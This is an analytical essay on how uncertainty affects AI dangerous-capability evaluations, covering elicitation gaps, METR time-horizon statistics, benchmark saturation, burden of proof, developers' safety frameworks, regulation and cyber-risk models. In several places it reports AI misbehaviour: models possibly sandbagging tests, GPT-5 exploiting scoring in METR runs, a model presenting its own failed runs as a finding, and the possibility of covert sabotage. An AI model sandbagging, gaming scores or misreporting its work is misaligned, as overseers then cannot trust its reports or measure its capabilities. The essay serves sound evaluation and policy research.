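The best reply starts from Barnett and Thiergart's own concession that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could do in principle. Evaluators who are better at this than the attackers can set a useful upper bound, and they have some advantages, such as access to fine-tuning and to versions without safety training.

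Evaluators' advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers have roughly the same access as evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states. They add that a state might find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to invest in eliciting a model's abilities, unless the model exceeds human ability or automates attacks on a large scale. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to elicit the relevant abilities.

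An upper bound on a system's capabilities doesn't have to be certain to be useful. If evaluators know how often their methods reveal an ability that is present, they can calculate how far a failure to find it should lower their estimate. Researchers can measure that rate by hiding an ability on purpose and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. It sometimes also recovered abilities that the examples didn't cover.

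This is good evidence that fine-tuning can uncover hidden skills, at least in the models of 2024. It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody hid on purpose, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good examples, which may be unavailable for abilities beyond those of human experts.

The reply is weakest for models that might act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model could use abilities that its evaluators never managed to elicit, or could deliberately do badly on a test. Evaluators can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, and METR judged this unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the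 measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

### How large the gap is

Early research suggested that the elicitation gap could be very large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. For each technique, it estimated how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

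Those figures probably overstate the typical gap, because researchers tend to publish techniques that work. But outside evaluators also found that elicitation matters. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on certain tasks that required a model to act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about one test set-up.

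More recent experiments also find that models can do more than initial tests showed, though the sizes of the gains are hard to compare. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), fine-tuning weaker open models closed 25% to 39% of the gap between them and a frontier model on chemical-weapons tasks. Prompting Mythos 5.1 to continue after it had stopped early on the browser-exploit test raised its average by only about 7%.

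The small gain for Mythos 5.1 may mean that elicitation gaps are shrinking. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models might need less help from outside software, because developers would train them directly to carry out long tasks. But one minor change to one test can't establish that the gaps are shrinking, and the same model might gain much more from a different technique.

The gap between a model's score and what it can actually do depends on the model, the task and how hard the evaluators have already tried, so these results don't justify a standard correction, such as adding 20% to every score. A score of 5% leaves far more room for improvement than a score of 90%. Evaluators can estimate the gap better by tracking how much each round of elicitation adds to the score. If the last few rounds added almost nothing, the remaining gap is probably smaller, although the buffer-overflow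 test shows that a new approach can still produce a sudden jump.

### METR's task-length estimates

Even with good elicitation, the statistical uncertainty can be very large. METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), are a useful example because METR publishes both its method and its error bars.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by averaging the times of the people who completed it. The average is a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts. METR then runs the AI model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped logistic curve that gives the chance of success at each task length:

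chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours.

METR says that its intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction because its tasks are few and varied. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could be 2.3 times lower than the estimate or 5.5 times higher. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

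A few long tasks can strongly influence the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

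The choice of curve also affects the estimates. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

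Trends are more robust than individual estimates. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. That helps someone forecasting progress, but a developer with a fixed capability threshold needs an accurate estimate for a particular model.

### When a model solves nearly every task

To estimate a model's limit, evaluators need some tasks it can do and some it can't. Once it can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test is *saturated*, and the results no longer show how much more the model can do.

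Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks once each, and b is 1 in METR's formula. The best-fitting time horizon is 37 hours if the model completes seven tasks, 64 hours if it completes eight, and 144 hours if it completes nine. A single task made impossible by bad design could therefore more than halve the estimate.

If the model completes all ten tasks, no time horizon fits best, because a longer one always fits better. A model with a time horizon of 1,000 hours would complete all ten about 85% of the time, and one with a time horizon of 10,000 hours about 98% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes between them. A perfect result still gives a lower bound, because a model with a time horizon below about 46 hours would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it.

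METR's tests came close to this situation in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and Cotra says this is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. In May, after adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench. It states that both scores are at the limit of what the tests can measure.

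Once a model saturates a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its capability, and evaluators have to rely on their prior to estimate how far above that bound it might be. Suppose a perfect score shows only that the model in the running example is at 50 or higher. Evaluators who started with the narrow curve would then estimate an average of 58 and a 4.6% chance of exceeding 70. Those who started with the wide curve would estimate an average of 66 and a 32% chance, so the same test result would leave them with a much higher estimate of the risk.

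The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which has several difficulty levels. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. The result at the hardest difficulty shows much more about the model's limits.

Long software tasks are harder to supply. Cotra notes that METR's longest tasks are few, and that their human completion times are more often guesses than measurements. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks allow the tests to measure greater ability, but uncertainty remains if the lengths of those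 tasks are also estimates. Given Fithian's result, a modest gain in ability could also produce a large jump in the time horizon if difficulty levels off again beyond the longest tasks.

### Evidence that tests overstate ability

Passing a test proves that a model has a skill only if models without the skill can't pass. Anything that lets them pass makes a high score less alarming. Suppose evaluators start with a 5% chance that a model has some skill, and their test passes 90% of models that have it but also 10% of those that don't. A pass then raises the chance to only 32%.

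Training that prepares models for a test can inflate their scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare it to teaching a high-school student to do well on the SAT. Contamination, where the test material appears in the training data, has a similar effect. The size of that effect varies, and researchers can sometimes check for it. Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, so models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, against 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, but top human players' win rate rose only from about 85% to 95%. In this case, prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain the high scores.

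Models also cheat by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR detected many cases in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs and changes the scores where necessary, but any cases they miss leave the time-horizon estimate too high.

Statistical errors can also push scores up. METR expects noise in the estimated human completion times to make the 50% time horizons of the most capable models look longer than they are. One method gives a reduction of about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler's correction for people's failed attempts makes the estimated horizons longer. METR also thinks its contractors take longer than experts would in their own jobs, because the contractors don't know the background. An eight-hour time horizon may therefore correspond to less than eight hours of an experienced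 employee's work.

The main reason tests overstate capabilities may be that their tasks are unlike real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring. Its November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

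In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each model had one attempt per task, no human help, and about the same background information as a new employee. Hong and colleagues report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria for human work, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

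A second round in November included newer models, and again none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that this was true even of the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. So a high benchmark score can overstate how useful a model is in practice.

The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger discrepancy. Naam compares time horizons projected from benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the discrepancy may come from Naam's method, which converts a general benchmark index into a time horizon instead of using METR's direct measurements. The comparison is still a reason not to treat hours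 on METR's scale as hours of ordinary work.

Elicitation gaps may still matter. A model can score below its true ability on a test and still do worse at real work than the test suggests. Epoch's study may also understate what the models can do, since each had only one attempt and no help. A malicious user could try repeatedly and correct the model's mistakes.

The balance between these errors probably depends on the threat. In hacking, a program can often check at once whether an attack worked, so an attacker can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. A low test score is therefore likely to understate the danger. Laboratory biology is slower, and a novice may not recognise a mistake until an experiment fails, so a high score on written questions may overstate what they could achieve with the model. An expert using the model could catch many of its mistakes, so for an expert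 the written score may be too low.

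## The case that developers must show danger is absent

On one view, when evaluators can't tell whether a model is dangerous, the developer must show that the danger is absent, and until it does, the model stays unreleased or under stronger safeguards. People can hold this view without claiming that uncertainty raises the estimated risk. Even if the best guess is reassuring, wide error bars count against release because they leave the developer unable to prove its case.

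Whoever bears the *burden of proof* must produce the evidence, and loses if it is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be. A rule that puts the burden on developers but sets no standard doesn't specify how wide an error bar can be before it blocks a release.

### The precedent from other industries

Operators in many safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power, have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A lack of evidence that the system is unsafe isn't enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that operators often also have to show that they can't reasonably reduce the risk any further. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In US aviation the regulator, not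 the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic failures may occur.

The strongest case for treating AI the same way is that the developer has the model, the test records and the staff, so it can usually reduce the uncertainty more cheaply than a regulator can. It also earns the revenue from a release, while outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. And some of the possible harms are irreversible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, points out that older industries improved safety by learning from accidents, which may not be possible with AI if the first accident is global.

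That last argument also weakens the comparison with aviation. Regulators can demand strong proof that an aircraft is safe partly because engineers have learned from decades of accidents how aircraft fail. AI developers have much less experience on which to base such proof, even though they have a stronger reason to provide it in advance.

### The standard of proof as a number

Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the chance that the model's score exceeds 70 is below 5%. In the running example, the model passes on the narrow curve, where the chance is 2.3%, and fails on the wide curve, where it is 15.9%. The best guess is 50 in both cases, so the model fails on the wide curve only because the developer's evidence is too imprecise.

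For a bell curve, the model passes if

best guess + z × standard deviation < 70

where z is a multiplier that grows as the standard gets stricter. It is about 1.64 for a 5% standard and 2.33 for a 1% standard. The table shows what each standard demands.

| Chance of exceeding 70 must be below | Best guess must be below, narrow curve | Best guess must be below, wide curve | Standard deviation must be below, if the best guess is 50 |
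|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 70 | no limit |
| 5% | 53.6 | 37.1 | 12.2 |
| 1% | 46.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 39.1 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

If the developer only has to show that the model is more likely than not to be below 70, the width of the curve makes no difference. Any stricter standard is harder to meet when the curve is wider. Widening the curve lowers the chance of exceeding 70 only when the curve is centered above 70, and a model with such a curve fails either way.

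The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose critics had to show with 95% confidence that a model was over 70 before anyone could restrict it. The best guess would then have to be above about 86 on the narrow curve, or 103 on the wide one. On the narrow curve, a model with a best guess between 54 and 86 is restricted if the developer bears the burden and unrestricted if critics do. On the wide curve that range runs from 37 to 103, so the burden of proof decides the outcome for a wider range of best guesses when uncertainty is greater.

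The regulator also has to decide what counts as evidence. If the evaluators start from the narrow curve, they put the chance of exceeding 70 at 2.3% before any testing, and the model passes without a test. If they then run a test that reads 75, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5, the chance rises to 50% and the model fails. With the same reading but a standard deviation of 20, shrinkage pulls the best guess back to 55, the chance is 4.7%, and the model passes, so a developer could meet the standard by running a worse test.

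One remedy is to ignore the prior and require the test reading plus 1.64 times its error to be below 70. A reading of 75 then fails however noisy the test is, and a reading of 50 passes only if the error is below 12.2. This fits the idea of a burden of proof better, because the developer can't rely on assumptions it hasn't tested. But it also disregards real knowledge, so a developer with a plainly weak model would have to pay for a precise test to confirm that the model is weak.

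### Safety buffers

Developers can apply the same standard by using a safety buffer instead of calculating a probability for each model. They set a trigger below the danger line and act when their best guess reaches it. In the running example, the 5% standard corresponds to a buffer of 16.4 points on the narrow curve, which puts the trigger at 53.6, and a buffer of 32.9 points on the wide curve.

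A fixed buffer stops working if the tests become less precise. If the developer keeps its trigger at 53.6 while the narrow curve turns into the wide one, the model at 50 still passes, although its chance of exceeding 70 is now 15.9%. A model just below the trigger would also pass, with a 21% chance of exceeding 70.

The buffer may also have to cover changes after the test. If the evaluators expect better tools and prompts to add 8 points, the trigger on the narrow curve falls to 45.6, and the model at 50 fails even though the test was precise enough.

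### Whether anything can be ruled out

A literal demand for proof that danger is absent would forbid every release, even of models that no one worries about, because nobody can rule out danger completely. Some strong versions of the precautionary principle are open to this objection.

Even if developers can't prove that danger is absent, regulators can hold them to a numerical standard. Aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures are rarer than a stated rate, not that a crash is impossible. The right number depends on the size of the possible harm relative to the benefit. If releasing a model brings a benefit worth 50 units, and the model would do 1,000 units of harm if it were over the danger line, the expected harm equals the benefit when the chance of being over the line is 5%. If the harm would be 100,000 units, the break-even chance is 0.05%.

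A regulator that chose its standard in this way would be weighing benefits against drawbacks, as someone who goes by expected value does. The burden of proof would still make a difference, because the regulator would fix the threshold before seeing the results, and a developer that produced no evidence would lose by default.

A more practical form of the objection is that the right number may be too small to demonstrate. If a system has never failed in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show by testing alone that an aircraft fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of flight without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. If three independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing,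 the chance that all three fail is one in a billion.

AI developers can't similarly divide a model into parts with known failure rates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and are less useful when risks are numerous or poorly defined. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and it may falsely reassure people that no such danger exists.

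A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may still be able to show that its safeguards make harm unlikely. Suppose the wide curve is right, so the model has a 15.9% chance of exceeding 70, and the safeguards on a model above 70 have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that the model exceeds 70 and its safeguards fail is then 1.6%, which would meet a 5% standard for the two together. But the developer would then have to show how reliable the safeguards are. SaferAI's study found that none of the 12 companies it assessed had set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

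### Anthropic's policy

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, included a numerical safety buffer. Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and aimed to set its triggers a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model just below a trigger could then gain fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. If ability depends on effective compute, only that factor of 1.5 remained to cover errors in the tests.

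According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The sixfold buffer lasted about a year. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in one area its tests had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had used rough predictions because its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

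Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the number with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that each model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, but it didn't quantify "sufficiently far". This duty put the full burden of proof on the developer, because a developer that couldn't rule out a threshold would have to act as if the model had reached it. Version 2.0 also lengthened the testing interval to six months.

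By February 2026, Anthropic was finding this standard hard to meet. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Its stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while competitors with weaker protections went ahead.

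Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the burden of proof mainly as a recommendation to the industry. At each capability threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, or that its systems won't carry out dangerous sabotage. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It commits instead to publishing a report every three to six months that assesses each threat and the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. A release therefore depends on a judgement of overall risk, and failing to rule out a capability doesn't by itself determine the outcome.

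Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this judgement through a chain of claims in ordinary words. For example, it argues that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect. It lists as a limitation that the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Readers can see where the argument is weakest, but not what probability would have changed the decision.

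Uncertainty still affects whether a model reaches a threshold. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is "plausible" that a widely trusted system could carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. Plausibility is a low standard, so doubt is a reason for caution. The threshold for automated research can be met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation plausibly explains much of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic judged this threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

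In one part of the policy, doubt about competitors weakens Anthropic's obligation to be cautious. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument. It makes a related promise if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies if Anthropic can't tell what competitors are doing, and it expects to lack this information often. It could still pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but does not commit to it.

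### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do the same during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. As worded, these requirements apply when a model is found to have reached the level, which is closer to acting on proof of danger than to acting because danger has not been ruled out.

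OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group then reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation. The word "sufficiently" leaves them to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, as "strong argument" does for Anthropic.

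OpenAI moved towards a stricter burden of proof in 2026. In August it tightened its safeguards because of preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was revising its safety framework. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a system that requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, so a developer would have to justify itself well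 before the public could use the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* accounts for uncertainty in its tests. Since the first version in 2024, the company has used early-warning evaluations, which raise an alert when a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. The alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. Possible danger is enough to trigger these steps, and the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level serves as a safety buffer.

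An early warning can start the process, but it doesn't determine how much doubt may remain at the final decision, which depends on a different kind of evidence. Google DeepMind uses safety cases to justify releasing models that have reached a dangerous level, so it must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to SaferAI's study, the version of the company's framework it assessed defined the dangerous levels only as bringing a "heightened risk of severe harm". For misalignment, that version explicitly set no limit on acceptable risk because it treated those levels as exploratory.

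### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most explicit rule about uncertainty. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues explain that signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that users might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, halt the release or withdraw the model.

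This comes close to requiring a company to stop when it cannot rule out danger, because a company with less reliable tests needs a larger margin and must stop at a lower measured level of risk. But the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' policies often omit the margin. A regulator could object more easily to a missing margin than to one that is too small.

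California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least a set number of casualties or amount of damage, but it doesn't state what probability is acceptable or how certain a developer must be. In effect, it enforces whichever trigger the developer has written down. A developer that promised to rule out a capability would therefore take on a legal risk that vaguer wording would avoid. According to SaferAI's study, it is unclear what counts as a violation.

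The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a test that requires judging overall risk. After negotiations with the governor, the law moved closer to California's approach. GovAI counts the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on companies' own safety frameworks, so vague wording in a company's policy can also weaken the law.

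Companies subject to several of these regimes have to reconcile them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses the term "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so the company's own thresholds remain central to how it meets both sets of rules.

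### How well companies define acceptable risk

SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score for defining how much risk a company would accept was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. No company set a maximum acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity.

Some companies defined severe harm but didn't state how likely it could be before they would refuse to release a model. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Without a maximum acceptable probability, nobody can work out whether a particular error bar is too wide. In the running example, this is like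 setting the danger line at 70 without choosing between a 5% standard and a 0.1% one.

The low scores partly reflect the comparison with industries that have had decades to develop their standards. SaferAI also scored written commitments, not how well companies carried them out, and it assessed Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. These limits matter less for the missing probabilities, since a company either states one or doesn't. Anthropic's newer policy still gives no general figure for acceptable catastrophic risk.

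## How harm depends on capability: the evidence

Uncertainty about a model's capabilities raises expected harm if harm accelerates over the range where the model's score might fall, and lowers it if harm levels off there. We can't determine mathematically which of these is true of real attacks. People who expect harm to accelerate usually argue that an attacker has to get through every one of a serious attack's many stages, while those who expect it to level off point to everything an attacker needs besides a capable model.

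### Attacks that need every stage to succeed

Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker who reaches a stage has a 50% chance of getting through it. The whole attack then succeeds 3.1% of the time. Now suppose the evaluators aren't sure how much the model helps, and think the chance is equally likely to be 20% at every stage or 80% at every stage. The attack succeeds 0.03% of the time in the first case and 32.8% in the second, for an average of 16.4%. That is more than five times the original figure, although the average chance at each stage is still 50%.

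The increase happens only because the stages get easier or harder together. If the evaluators' doubts about the five stages are independent, the average chance of success stays at 3.1%. All five stages are then at 80% only one time in 32, instead of one time in two.

Uncertainty about the model's general ability is largely shared between stages, because the attacker uses the same model throughout. Evaluators who have underestimated how well it plans, writes code or recovers from mistakes have probably underestimated it at most stages. Other uncertainty affects fewer stages. For example, evaluators who find out whether a company has patched its servers learn little about whether criminals can launder the ransom. If only three of the five stages depend on the model and the other two stay at 50%, the average chance of success is 6.5%, about double the original figure.

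Many risk models don't account for how uncertainty shared between stages can raise estimated risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. They note that simpler models often treat variables as independent or only weakly related, while a Bayesian network can represent how events at one stage depend on events at another. The cyber model by Anterola and colleagues uses a single figure for each stage and neglects correlation between stages, so shared uncertainty can't raise its estimates. SaferAI's cyber models, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, preserve some of the correlation because each simulation takes all its numbers from one expert. This avoids combining one expert's high estimate of AI's help at one stage with another expert's low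 estimate at the next.

The chance of success can't keep accelerating as capability rises, because no stage can succeed more than 100% of the time. In the running example, suppose the chance of passing each stage follows an S-shaped logistic curve, from 27% at a score of 40 to 50% at 50 and 73% at 60. The chance of completing all five stages then accelerates up to a score of about 66, where the attack succeeds 40% of the time, and rises more slowly after that. With a best guess of 50, the average chance of success is 9.6% on the narrow curve and 19.4% on the wide one. With a best guess of 70, it is 51% on the narrow curve and 50% on the wide one. On these assumptions, the acceleration ends where the whole attack succeeds between 37% and 50% of the time, however many stages there are. The argument for convexity is therefore strongest for attacks that still usually fail.

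The argument that uncertainty raises estimated risk is also weaker when attackers have alternatives. If an attacker can enter a network by either of two independent routes, and each works 50% of the time, the attacker gets in 75% of the time. If it is equally likely that both routes work 20% of the time or that both work 80% of the time, the average falls to 66%. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose an attacker makes 50 independent attempts at a five-stage attack in which every stage must succeed. The chance of at least one success is 80% if each stage has a 50% success rate, but only 51% if the stages are equally likely to all have a 20% rate or all have an 80% rate.

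So the same uncertainty can raise the average number of successes while lowering the chance of at least one. The average matters more for ransomware, where each success does separate damage, while the chance of at least one success matters more for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. Shared uncertainty may lower that chance if attackers can make many attempts.

### Why harm might level off

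A more capable model doesn't create more people who want to attack, and attackers still need money, equipment and somewhere to hide. In SaferAI's models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest source of change in harm. The reasons given with the estimates were the risk of attracting the police and the lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Criminals also can't extort more than their victims have.

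Some attackers also have little room to improve. If an attacker already gets through a stage 85% of the time without AI, even a perfect model can raise that rate by a factor of less than 1.2. Skilled groups are in this position at more stages than novices are. Subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so this baseline doesn't by itself make harm level off. But including the baseline does make the effect of uncertainty look smaller as a share of total harm.

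Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Suppose the harm attackers could do if defences didn't improve doubles with each step in capability, from 10 units to 20, 40 and 80. If defenders prevent none of it at the first step, 25% at the second, 50% at the third and 75% at the fourth, the remaining harm is 10, 15, 20 and 20 units, so it levels off even though attackers' abilities are accelerating. If defenders take a year to catch up, however, harm during that year still doubles with each step.

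These limits matter only if they apply within the range of capabilities the system might have, and some may change. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI agents can run attacks at machine speed without human help, the number of attacks may depend on the agents' capability rather than on the number of criminals.

### Cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide data for expected-harm models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use much the same formula as Anterola and colleagues, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They first estimate each factor without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. Simulations combine the answers into a range of possible yearly harm.

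Another reason to expect harm to accelerate as capability grows is that the factors behind it multiply. SaferAI's cyber models use four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Harm roughly doubles if AI raises all four by 20%, and nearly quadruples if it raises them by 40%.

SaferAI's nine attack models each compare three levels of AI capability: none, the best available in late 2025, and enough to complete every task in two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine, the best AI of 2025 increased expected harm, and the highest level increased it further. The explanations for the estimates often involved narrow bottlenecks. According to the explanations for attacks on large infrastructure, for example, the AI models of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but one able to complete every benchmark task probably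 could. Such a bottleneck would keep harm nearly flat until AI got past it, after which harm would rise steeply.

This is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Nine human experts assessed only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. For the others, SaferAI relied on experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human estimates of total harm rose steadily as the hardest task the AI could complete got harder, but the simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for a more capable model. In the ransomware comparison, the humans expected larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nobody knows how far apart the three levels are on any natural scale of capability, which makes it hard to tell a curve from a straight line.

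Direct tests of complete attacks give better evidence. Anterola and colleagues report how these models performed, each with the same computing budget, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
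| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Progress from 11 steps to 16 produced no complete attacks, while progress from 16 to 22 produced several, as one would expect if success requires completing every step. But the samples are small. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and Mythos Preview succeeded in only three of ten attempts in an earlier evaluation.

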